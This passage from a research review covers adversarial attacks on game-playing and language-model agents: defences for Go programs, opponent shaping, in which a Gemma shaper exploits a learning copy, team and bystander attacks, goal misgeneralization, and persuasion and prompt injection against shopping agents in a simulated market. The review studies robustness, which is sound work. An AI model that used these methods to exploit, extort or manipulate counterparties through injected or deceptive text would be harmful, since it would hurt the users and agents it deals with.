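The other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, and only one player knows which is the target. The other has to work it out from its opponent's movements. Attacks failed in the original version. Czempin and Gleave then let the players send each other symbols that had no effect on the game or the rewards. An ideal player would ignore them, but attackers succeeded once there were 50 possible symbols. The attacker could influence the victim through an input the victim did not need, as with the runner that played better when it could not see its attacker.

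In Simple Push, a victim trained against just two opponents did about as well under attack as a self-play agent did against its usual opponent. Training against sixteen gave no better results. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number needed may depend more on how many distinct strategies a game allows than on how many situations can arise. They also point out that a modest defence is more useful if the owner can limit how often outsiders play against the agent.

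*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) proposes training algorithms with provable guarantees, intended to produce a policy that nobody can exploit. Such a guarantee would cover new attackers as well as known ones, which training against a list of opponents cannot ensure.

### Three defences for Go programs

The most thorough tests of retraining concern the cyclic attack on Go programs, in which the attacker captures a large ring of stones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, expected Go to favour defenders because the programs are far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a novice can quickly learn to defend against the cyclic attack. For each of the three defences they tested, they froze the defended program and trained new attackers against it with the earlier method, usually starting from an existing attacker.

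KataGo's developer had already introduced one defence, training on chosen positions. From December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions that contained vulnerable rings. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other kinds of ring. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new cyclic attacker that won 65% of games against the version from December 2023. The developer then added positions from the new attacker's games to KataGo's training. Another new attacker, whose rings were larger and more elongated, won 75% of games against the version from May 2024.

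They also found an attack that did not involve rings. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one stone back. The attacker has arranged the board so that this capture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

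For the next defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they retrained KataGo, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then retrained the attacker against the new version. The retrained versions generally beat the latest attacker and all the earlier ones, so the training was not just cycling through the same strategies. Even so, the ninth attacker won 59% of games against the final version of KataGo.

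The team also trained an attacker without using the intermediate versions, since an outsider would not have seen them. It started from an early attacker that did not use rings, but it still discovered a cyclic attack. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The original attacker had won 97% at 4,096 visits against the undefended program, so the nine rounds made a new attack much harder to find when KataGo searched for longer. They also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The undefended program won 66% of its games against the defended one, a larger drop in ordinary performance than mixed training caused in the runner.

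The remaining defence was to change the type of neural network. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer. They estimate that, at 32,768 visits per move, it plays as well as the best humans. A new cyclic attacker won 78% of games against the program even when the program used twice as many visits. The original attacker, which was not trained against this program, still won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. A much deeper transformer might do better. The researchers also cite a separate project whose network combined a transformer with a convolutional network. It resisted a set of ring positions better but was still vulnerable.

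The table shows the new attackers' results. The last column compares the computation used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with the computation used to train the victim.

| Defence | New attacker | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | Gives KataGo a chance to waste two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
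| Chosen positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | Same cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Chosen positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with larger rings | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Chosen positions, May 2024 | Same attacker with larger rings | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
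| Nine rounds | Trained from an early attacker without rings | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Trained from the original cyclic attacker | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The attack in the last row looks compute-heavy because the transformer it targets was trained for only 563 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor working for a day), compared with more than 20,000 for each version of KataGo. Adapting an existing attacker to the transformer took another 409 GPU-days.

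Anyone who already has an attacker can therefore train a new one with much less computation than the table suggests. The attacker with larger rings took 3,671 GPU-days in total, but 3,378 of those went into training an earlier attacker. The remaining 293 were about 0.7% of the computation used to train the victim.

### Why known attacks are cheap to block and new ones are not

During the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as retraining KataGo. A defender with a copy of the attacker can generate as many examples of its attack as it needs, and only has to learn to respond to them. The attacker has to search for an attack that works, but it only needs to find one variation that the defender's training missed.

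The rings in ring attacks vary in size, position, and the stones inside them. A human player can defend against all of them in much the same way, but KataGo's network seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule. A human expert on the team could carry out several of the new attacks by hand, so exploiting a repaired program did not always require a trained attacking program.

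A repaired program will look safe if its owner tests it only against known attackers. Tseng and colleagues judge a defence by whether it holds against an attacker trained after the defence is complete, and none of their three defences held. They still think a Go program could become fully robust if it trained against a large enough collection of attacks. That would require a more efficient way to find attacks, or a network that learns more from each one.

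Frequent releases might also help. The attacker trained without the intermediate versions needed about 500 GPU-days to win 60% of games against KataGo at 256 visits, or five days on 100 GPUs if the work divided evenly. Daily releases would not give this attacker time to finish, but the attack might work on the next version too. In the nine rounds, attacks usually failed against the next version because KataGo had trained on them. Retraining an agent for other reasons may not give the same protection.

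Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating the victim during play, while attackers are still learning to beat it, but they did not test this.

### How one agent can steer another agent's learning

Most research on victims that learn during play is from the attacker's perspective and concerns opponent shaping. An ordinary learning agent only adjusts to the other agent's behaviour, while a shaper also considers how its own behaviour will change what the other agent learns.

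The coffee stalls show what difference this makes. Suppose the rival charges the high price with probability $m$ on the day after the program does, and always charges the low price on the day after the program charges the low one. If the program charges the high price on a share $p$ of days, their average daily earnings are

$$\text{program} = 40 + (50m - 30)\,p, \qquad \text{rival} = 40 + (50 - 30m)\,p$$

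The program reviews its earnings every Sunday and increases $p$ if a higher $p$ would have earned it more. The more it would have gained, the larger the change. Here it changes $p$ by $(50m - 30)/100$, but $p$ cannot exceed 1. The table shows what happens when $p$ starts at 0.2 and the rival keeps $m$ the same.

| Rival's $m$ | Rival's daily earnings this week | Program's $p$ next week | Rival's daily earnings next week | Rival's daily earnings in the long run |
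|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 46.40 | 0.20 | 46.40 | 46.40 |
| 0.7 | 45.80 | 0.25 | 47.25 | 69.00 |
| 0.8 | 45.20 | 0.30 | 47.80 | 66.00 |

A rival that considers only this week prefers 0.6 or even lower. One that looks a single update ahead prefers 0.8, because generosity makes the program raise its prices faster. One that plans many updates ahead prefers 0.7, which is just generous enough to keep the program raising its prices.

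An early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), published in 2018, looks one update ahead. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be their expected total rewards. An ordinary learner changes $\theta_1$ to increase $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. LOLA tries to increase

$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)\big)$$

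The added term is the opponent's next update, which goes in the direction that would increase the opponent's reward fastest, and $\eta$ is the opponent's learning rate. When two LOLA agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and learned together, they learned tit-for-tat, so shaping does not have to hurt the other agent.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes LOLA's main weaknesses: it has to know the opponent's learning rule, its calculations are sensitive to random noise, and it considers only the opponent's next update. Model-free methods avoid these problems by learning from experience how opponents react. In Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS, 2022), the shaper plays a series of games against an opponent that updates its policy after each one. The shaper tries to maximize its total reward over the whole series, so it can accept losses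 in early games if they lead the opponent to learn a policy that gives the shaper more reward later.

M-FOS splits the shaper into one part that plays the games and another that directs it. A later method, SHAPER, uses a single network with a memory that lasts from one game to the next. This memory lets the shaper react to recent moves and keep track of how the opponent is changing.

### A language model that exploits a learner

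Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models and called their method ShapeLLM. They replaced the original's special network memory with a written summary in the shaper's prompt, which showed what both players did in the last round and how often each outcome had occurred since the start of the series. The opponent saw only the last round.

Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, and chose one of two actions by answering with a single symbol. Each series had five games of 20 rounds. The opponent updated its weights by reinforcement learning after every game, while the shaper updated its weights only after the whole series, based on its total reward. For comparison, the researchers also trained two ordinary learners together.

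In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The victim averaged 1.00 points a round against another ordinary learner and 0.10 against the shaper, which averaged 3.96.

A player who always defects gets 4 points when the opponent cooperates and 1 when the opponent defects, so it is guaranteed at least 1 point a round. No policy can guarantee more, because the opponent may defect every round. The victim therefore earned 0.90 points a round less than it could have guaranteed by always defecting, or 18 points less over a 20-round game.

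The table adds the other games. Its second column, calculated from the payoffs, shows the best average that a fixed policy can guarantee.

| Game | Guaranteed by a fixed policy | Victim against an ordinary learner | Victim against the shaper | Shaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 3.96 |
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0.03 | −0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chicken | 1 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 2.98 |
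| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1 | 1.00 | 2.86 | 5.88 |
| Stag hunt | 1 | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In chicken, each player does best by going straight while the other swerves, but they crash if both go straight. The shaper went straight from early in training, and the victim learned to swerve. The shaper took the gains, but the victim still got the minimum it could have secured by always swerving.

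The prisoner's dilemma result is worse for the victim than the extortion that Press and Dyson described. An extortioner leaves its victim at least as well off as mutual defection would. Here the victim ended up cooperating with a shaper that almost always defected. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the victim cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing.

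In theory, a no-regret learner's average loss per round in a zero-sum game like matching pennies shrinks towards zero. The victim in this experiment lost almost every round, so it cannot have been a no-regret learner. An agent that keeps learning therefore does not necessarily have the protection proved for certain learning rules. The researchers had reduced the victim's learning rate in this game to a tenth of its usual value, because ordinary learners otherwise became predictable even when they played each other. The lower rate may have made it harder for the victim to escape exploitation.

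All the scores come from games played after training ended. They show what the shaper taught the victim to do, but not how long the victim would have continued to do it. If the victim had kept learning and sometimes tried defecting, it might have discovered that defecting scored higher.

The shaper's extra information does not explain its success in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. When an ordinary learner received a summary of the current game, its results hardly changed. This control is imperfect because the learner's summary restarted with each game, while the shaper's covered the whole series. The victim's starting behaviour also made little difference. Victims that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% and 25% of the time all earned less than 0.1 a round. However, the researchers chose the shaper's training settings separately for different games and victims, while the victim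 mostly used standard settings. An attacker with less opportunity to tune its settings might do worse.

### When shaping helps both sides

Shaping can also leave the victim better off. In the stag hunt, two players each get 4 points if they both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Hunting a hare is safer and gives 3 points or 1. In 90% of the runs with two ordinary learners, both settled on hares. When one player was a shaper, both consistently learned to hunt the stag and got 3.96 points a round. Hunting the stag together was also the best outcome for the shaper, so its own incentives were enough to make it help the victim.

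In the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues got cooperation only after they raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, leaving the victim's payoffs unchanged. The shaper then led the victim to cooperate in all runs, and the victim's average payoff rose from 1.00 to 2.86. A victim with a fixed policy of always defecting would have been safe from the hostile shaper but would have missed this gain.

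Weis and colleagues found that two self-interested shapers can reach cooperation without a bonus. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 1 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player loses 1. The agents they trained to extort a frozen model earned about 0.9 or 1.25 a round, depending on the training method. They then trained pairs of these extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and weight updates strengthened this tendency. With one of the two training methods, though, some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

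They also trained agents from the beginning in a mixed group, where half of each agent's games were against another learner and half were against simple fixed policies. These agents learned to cooperate with each other. Agents trained without the fixed policies learned to defect. So did agents that were told at the start of each game whom they were playing, because they no longer needed to work it out from the opponent's behaviour. In this experiment, the ability to adapt to an opponent made the agents open to extortion but also allowed them to cooperate with each other.

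These results come from small models and games with two actions. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that larger models might be harder to shape or better at shaping others, and that agents that can talk could make promises or threats.

### Agents that adapt within a match

An agent with frozen weights can also adapt to its opponent in context. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent to do this in Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, two small versions of the game. One part of its network processes the current hand, and another processes all earlier hands against the same opponent. In training, the agent played against strong agents, older copies of itself and deliberately flawed players, such as one that nearly always raises and one that nearly always folds.

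To measure what the record contributed, the researchers hid it from the trained agent and changed nothing else. The table shows the agent's average winnings in big blinds per hand.

| Opponents | With earlier hands | Without earlier hands |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, flawed players from training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc, new flawed players | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn, flawed players from training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
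| Kuhn, new flawed players | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Hiding the record puts the agent in a situation it rarely met in training, which could exaggerate the difference. But a separately trained agent with no access to earlier hands also won only about 0.5 in Leduc against the players from training, so most of the gain in Leduc is probably real.

Murgoci and colleagues also report that the agent came close to breaking even against an equilibrium policy in Leduc, and take this as a sign that it remained a sound player. But an agent that breaks even against an equilibrium policy can still be easy to exploit, as the rock-heavy program in rock-paper-scissors is. Nearly all the flawed players in the tests followed the same policy throughout. An attacker could instead pretend to fold too often, wait for the agent to start bluffing more, and then call its bluffs. The researchers did not train an attacker to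 do this.

Language models do not automatically adapt in this way. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate the price of an item 20 times in a row. Both copies could see the record of earlier negotiations, but in most pairings they did about as well in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

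The researchers then gave one negotiator a procedure to follow before each message:

1. A second language model reads the record, summarizes how the opponent behaves and plays the opponent's part.
2. The negotiator thinks of several strategies, usually five, and writes a possible message for each.
3. It plays out the rest of the negotiation for each message, with the second model answering for the opponent.
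4. It sends the message that led to the best simulated result.

With this procedure, the negotiator improved over repeated negotiations and did better than with simpler methods in most tests. It also did better against opponents that used other published ways of adapting. Extra thinking time without the simulation helped much less and sometimes worsened the results.

Liu and colleagues prove that for every fixed policy in their negotiation games, there is some opponent against which it earns only a tiny fraction of what it could have. For example, an opponent might agree to a good deal only after receiving one particular message, so a policy that rarely sends this message will rarely get the deal. A negotiator that always plays safe can therefore miss out on a lot even if nobody exploits it.

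However, attackers could exploit their procedure. The second model imitates the opponent's average past behaviour and defaults to a favourable answer when its uncertainty is high. An opponent could behave agreeably while the stakes are low and change its behaviour when they rise. Deng and colleagues showed that an opponent can exploit learners that rely on past totals by creating a misleading history of this kind. Liu and colleagues tested opponents that adapted for their own benefit, but did not train any to mislead the procedure.

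### What a matched comparison would need

These experiments do not settle whether an agent is safer when its policy is frozen or when it keeps learning. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not attack a frozen copy of their victim, and Tseng and colleagues attacked only frozen programs. Weis and colleagues studied both cases, but their frozen victim and their learning extortioners started from different policies. Murgoci and colleagues used the same weights with and without earlier hands, but did not train an attacker against either version.

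A matched comparison would start with identical copies of one agent and change only how they are updated:

1. Freeze one copy, retrain another on a fixed schedule and let a third learn after every game.
2. Give the attackers of each copy the same computation, number of practice games and information about the victim.
3. Against the copy that learns after every game, use both an attacker trained on a frozen snapshot and a shaper that plays through many updates. The snapshot attacker shows whether learning defeats an ordinary attack, and the shaper shows whether it allows a new one.
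4. Add up each victim's earnings over the whole series of games, including what it loses before it adapts, and compare the total with what a fixed policy could have guaranteed.
5. Test all the copies against ordinary opponents afterwards, to see whether they have forgotten how to play them.

The comparison should also cover several learning rates, because a victim that learns very slowly is almost a fixed target and one that learns very quickly may be easy to steer.

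The number of practice games is hard to match between frozen and learning victims, because a frozen victim is the same in every game and a learning victim changes with each attempt. An attacker who has a copy of the learner and knows its update rule can reset it and rehearse an attack many times, while one who can only play against the deployed agent has to deal with whatever it learned from earlier attempts. Learning during play could therefore protect an agent well against attackers without a copy but poorly against those with one, so the experiment would have to test both kinds of attacker.

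## Experiments on teams and on games with partly shared interests

In the robot and Go contests, one side's loss was the other's gain, so an attacker only had to train to win. Many agents, such as cars that share a road, robots on a team, or programs that bargain over a price, have interests that partly overlap. An attacker trained to lower a victim's score in these settings may succeed in ways that reveal nothing about the victim.

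### Why sabotage says little about the victim

Suppose two robots carry a table out of a building with two exits. Each earns 1 point if they head for the same exit and nothing if they don't. One of them, the partner, can also drop the table, in which case each loses 1 point. The payoff table shows what each robot earns.

| | Partner goes left | Partner goes right | Partner drops the table |
|---|---|---|---|
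| Victim goes left | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Victim goes right | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Two robots carry a table together, and one of them, the victim, always goes left. If an attacker replaces the victim's partner and is rewarded for the victim's loss, the attacker will drop the table. The victim then loses a point, but so would any other robot in its position, whether its policy was good or bad.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, analyse a game of this kind and call the attacker's behaviour self-sabotage, because it acts against its own interest in the game. They propose that an attacker $\alpha$ should only use policies that are a best response to some policy its partner might have:

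$$\min_{\pi_\alpha} u_\nu(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_\alpha \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi') \ \text{for some partner policy } \pi'$$

Here $u_\nu$ is the score of the victim $\nu$, and $\mathrm{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of best responses to $\pi'$. Dropping the table breaks this rule, since going through either exit always earns more. Going right is allowed, because it is the best response to a partner who goes right. The victim then scores 0 where another policy would have scored 1, so the attack exposes a real weakness. In a zero-sum game the rule changes nothing, because the policy that hurts the victim most is already a best response to the victim.

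A victim that picks each exit half the time averages 0.5 with any partner the rule allows. No policy can guarantee more, but this one halves the victim's score with its usual partner. A victim that could see which way its partner was heading could avoid this loss.

The rule doesn't require the attacker to gain from how it treats the victim. An attacker that goes right also scores 0, so it is more like a stranger with different habits than a rival trying to gain.

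### Finding a sensible partner that the victim cannot work with

Checking the rule directly would mean searching through every policy a partner might have. Rational policy gradient, the method that Lauffer and colleagues developed, adds a third agent called the manipulator:

1. The attacker plays with the manipulator and changes its policy to raise its own reward.
2. The updated attacker plays with the frozen victim.
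3. The manipulator changes its policy so that the attacker's next update will lower the victim's score.
4. After many repetitions, the researchers discard the manipulator and keep the attacker.

The manipulator is an opponent shaper, like LOLA, but it shapes the attacker instead of the victim. The attacker also practises a little with the victim, again trying to do well, so that it doesn't fail just because it has never met such a partner. Lauffer and colleagues have not proved that the method always produces a policy that satisfies the rule.

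One experiment used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup in a shared kitchen. A victim trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the attacker. The victim had learned to expect the two cooks to move around each other clockwise. The attacker went anticlockwise, and each cook waited for the other to get out of the way.

To discover different ways of cooking in the same kitchen, an earlier method trained agents to do well with their own partners and badly with each other. These agents scored only 1.25 together because they sabotaged the game by standing in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could serve a meal, not because they had found different ways of cooking. When Lauffer and colleagues added the rationality rule to this method, the agents scored 240 together.

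A second test used a game in which two players collect red and green coins and then meet. One coin is drawn from each player's collection, and both players earn a point if the colours match. The players could not see each other's positions, so a victim had little chance to adapt. The table shows the average scores of three frozen victims. The comparative attack looks for a sensible partner with which the victim does badly and another agent does well.

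| How the victim was trained | Score in training | Unrestricted attack | Rational attack | Comparative rational attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against a rational attacker | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a comparative rational attacker | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unrestricted attacker collected no coins, so every victim scored zero. The first rational attack revealed almost no weakness in the self-play victim, but the comparative attack cut its score to 0.16. The self-play victim, which had the best training score, was therefore the easiest to undermine, and a tester who ran only the first rational attack would have missed this weakness.

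### Why agents fail with unfamiliar partners

A cooperative agent can meet a partner it can't work with even when nobody is attacking it. Lauffer and colleagues point out that self-play in a cooperative game pushes each copy to avoid the other's weaknesses instead of attacking them, because a partner's mistake loses points for both players. For example, two cooks who always walk clockwise during training don't learn what happens when one of them doesn't.

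The researchers paired agents from separate training runs and averaged each pair's score over 1,000 games. In two of the more complicated Overcooked kitchens, self-play agents scored very low with partners from other self-play runs. In two simpler kitchens, agents from different runs often learned the same habits and worked well together, but they often scored close to zero with agents trained by other methods. In one of these kitchens, two groups of self-play agents could not work together at all, although their training differed only in how strongly it encouraged random actions.

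Testing an agent with partners trained by the same method can make it look more adaptable than it is. Agents trained with the rational version of the diversity method played much better with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked. But in the coin game, the comparative attack cut one such agent's score from 0.98 to 0.25.

### One hostile member of a team

An attacker inside a larger team can also try to make the other members act against their common goal. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained one member of a team to do this while the others kept fixed policies. The attacker did not know the victims' weights or rewards and could not alter what they observed. It could see the full state of the game during training but relied on its own observations during the attack.

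Its reward was

$$r = r_\alpha + \lambda I$$

where $r_\alpha$ measures the damage to the team, $I$ measures the attacker's influence on the others and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that influence. To calculate $I$, one network predicts each victim's next action. A second agent learns by trial and error which combination of actions would be worst for the team. The attacker earns more when its behaviour makes those actions more likely.

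Li and colleagues started from mutual information, a common measure of influence, and kept only the part that reflects the attacker's effect on the victims. Full mutual information is high whenever the attacker's actions help to predict the victims' actions, so the attacker could raise it by going along with them. In a simulated robot task, an attack that used full mutual information was weaker than one with no influence term at all.

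Researchers tried the attack on ten small wheeled robots that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. One robot was the attacker. With four other attack methods, the attacker drove away and the rest gathered as usual, but with the new method, one other robot left the group and joined the attacker. The attacker's reward was the distance between all the robots, which it could increase just by driving off, so the lured robot is better evidence of influence than the score. The new method scored significantly higher than the others over ten trials of each, but the loss was still modest because most of the robots gathered normally.

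The method was also the strongest tested in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. In one task from the strategy game StarCraft II, a team of ten soldiers fought eleven. The attacker drew some of its teammates off course, so they reached the battle late and the first arrivals faced the enemy alone. The team also spread its fire over many targets instead of killing enemies one at a time.

### How much damage a random member does

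A team that contains an attacker has also lost a useful member. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that making one member act at random could greatly increase a team's failure rate. They object that Li and colleagues did not show whether the teams failed because of the attacker's influence or because they were one member short.

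The objection is weaker for the wheeled robots, because the other attack methods also took one robot out of the group and the remaining robots still gathered. In StarCraft, however, a missing soldier means less firepower and one more target for the enemy, so the team might lose even if its other members fought perfectly.

An experiment on a team therefore needs a control in which the same member acts at random, and preferably another in which it does nothing. Suppose a team wins 95% of its games when intact, 50% with a random member and 40% with a trained attacker. The attacker lowers the win rate by 55 percentage points, but a random member lowers it by 45, so the attack adds only 10. Another control could hide the attacker from its teammates, as Gleave and colleagues did with the robot runner. If the team's win rate recovers, the attacker was doing its damage through what its teammates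 saw.

### A neutral outsider

Peng and colleagues avoided the problem of the missing member by attacking from outside the team. Their attackers were neutral agents that moved around in the same environment but took no part in the victims' task and could not directly harm them. The attackers did not know the victims' policies or rewards and saw only part of what was happening. At the end of each training game they received the result and the condition of every victim, and a network estimated how much each step had contributed.

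The researchers tested the attack in StarCraft II and in a driving simulator. The table shows how often the victims completed their task.

| Task | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large walking machine against 30 small creatures | 100% | 10% |
| Eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Ten mixed units against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a motorway | 100% | 12% |
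| One car at a junction | 72% | 28% |

In StarCraft, the victims had trained alongside neutral units that moved at random, so bystanders were not new to them. However, a bystander can get in the way without misleading anyone. Three attacking cars shared the junction with the victim's car, and even an excellent driver may fail to get through if others block the road. The success rates do not separate obstruction from bad decisions by the victims. Hiding the attackers from the victims would help to separate the two here as well.

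Peng and colleagues also retrained a StarCraft team against its attackers. Its win rate rose from 0% to 80% under attack but fell from 95% to 35% without an attack. The original team would therefore be the better choice if attacks were expected to be rare.

### Attackers that see little of their victims

In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) attacked a team of predators that worked together to catch faster prey. The attackers controlled the prey. They could play against the frozen predators and knew how many there were, but didn't know their weights. They also could not always see the predators, which could be out of range, inside a forest or hidden at random.

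The attackers trained a separate policy for each number of predators they might see at one time. Some of these numbers were rare, so policies for similar numbers shared their training data. Training these policies took about 2.4% as long as training the victims.

The victims' performance, which combined how often they caught prey and how often they collided with it, fell to 52–59% of its normal level, depending on what limited the attackers' view. With two prey and three predators, the catch rate fell from 90% to 58% when the attackers lacked a quarter of the information about the predators. Attackers that could not see the predators at all still reduced it to 64%. This is possible because the victims' policies are fixed, so even a blind attacker can learn from its results which routes usually work.

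The normal level came from prey that moved in a straight line until they hit something, so the attackers might just have learned to run away well. Two other results suggest that they had found weaknesses in these particular predators. Prey trained by self-play were caught in 92% of games. Against predators that followed simple hand-written rules, the trained attackers were caught in 31% of games, slightly more than the 26% for the straight-line prey.

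Ma and colleagues also tested a team that switched between several fixed policies. Switching hardly helped if the attackers had practised against all of the policies. If they had practised against only a third of them, the attack lost up to 43% of its effect, but in a few settings it lost none. Keeping some policies secret may therefore partly protect a team.

### Following a misleading partner

The attackers in these experiments had to train against their victims, but an agent that has learned to trust its partners can also fail badly with a partner that never trained against it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe such an agent in *Goal Misgeneralization*. It moves through a simulated three-dimensional world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. The order changes at random between episodes, and the agent isn't told what it is. It gains reward for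 each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one.

During training, the world sometimes contained an expert, a program that visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the expert, remember the order and carry on alone if the expert disappeared, so it did not need to find the order by trial and error. It received no reward specifically for following, although it was also trained to predict where the expert was.

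After training the agent, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it despite repeated penalties. It still avoided obstacles and kept up with its partner, but it scored far worse than a policy of random actions. Its inputs included its recent rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem. A sensible agent would have stopped following the anti-expert after the first penalty and started to explore for itself.

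The reward was specified correctly. In training, following the partner and visiting the spheres in the right order led to the same behaviour, so nobody could tell from good results which one the agent had learned. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which the agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but it uses them for a goal that its designers did not intend. By "goal" they mean one that fits the agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent represents it internally.

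The anti-expert followed a set route and gained nothing from the agent's losses. But someone who wanted to undermine the agent could use the same method without access to its weights and without playing any practice games. The agent's useful ability to adapt to each new episode by watching its partner also made it vulnerable.

Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) later wrote in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that this failure emerged unintentionally from earlier work on agents that learn from others. Such failures can therefore arise without anyone designing them, but one case can't show how common they are.

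### Why skill made the outcome worse

Shah and colleagues compared this failure with a simpler one, in which they turned the agent's view of the world upside down and it got stuck near the edge of the map. An agent that does nothing or acts at random usually scores 0 or 1, because it reaches few spheres and some of those may be correct. The agent that followed the anti-expert scored much lower because it was good at reaching spheres.

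Suppose an agent loses one point for each wrong sphere it reaches. A clumsy agent that reaches two spheres loses at most two points, while a skilled one that follows its partner to twenty wrong spheres loses twenty, and a faster one would lose more. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that a better model of the world can make the outcome worse if a planning agent uses it to pursue the wrong goal. The skilled agent's failure is also harder to spot than a stuck agent's, because an agent that moves smoothly from sphere to sphere may look as if it is working.

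The obvious remedy is to train the agent with a wider range of partners, including unreliable ones, so that it learns when to stop following. Shah and colleagues tested a similar remedy in a video game. Agents trained with a coin always at the far right of the level ran to the end and usually ignored a coin placed elsewhere. When training instead placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agents learned to collect it wherever it was. Designers would find it much harder to anticipate all the ways a partner might mislead an agent than to vary the position of a coin.

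## Experiments with language-model agents that trade and negotiate

Language-model agents already shop, answer customers and negotiate with suppliers. Many copies of one frozen model may run at once, so a counterpart that learns how one copy chooses also learns something about all of them. In two-action games, ShapeLLM learned to exploit another language model. Agents that trade have many more options and can argue in ordinary language. Researchers have looked for habits in these agents that a counterpart could exploit, and have trained other agents to exploit them.

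### How frozen models choose what to buy

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which language models act for both customers and businesses. In the larger version, 100 customers deal with 300 restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives proposals and pays for one. A purchase is worth nothing to the customer if any item or extra is missing.

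When the search tool returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers. But the models rarely compared offers. They accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never accepted the third. For most models, being first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as being third. The smallest ratio was 4.5, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. A business could therefore gain more by replying faster than by improving its service or cutting its price.

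A customer loses nothing by taking the first proposal if the others are no better, so these ratios measure the reward for speed, not the customer's loss. But when the list of search results grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early, poor proposal, though the models may also have handled the longer lists poorly.

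The experiments also tested whether a business could attract payments by changing its own description. Some descriptions used false credentials, invented popularity or fear of competitors to persuade the customer's agent. Others used prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the agent.

| Customer's model | Effect of persuasion | Effect of prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none | Almost none |
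| GPT-4.1 | Small | Small |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Small | Some, from the stronger version in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the manipulator | Often all payments went to the manipulator |
| GPT-OSS-20B | More payments, especially after false credentials or invented popularity | Often all payments went to the manipulator |
| Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially after false credentials or invented popularity | Often all payments went to the manipulator |

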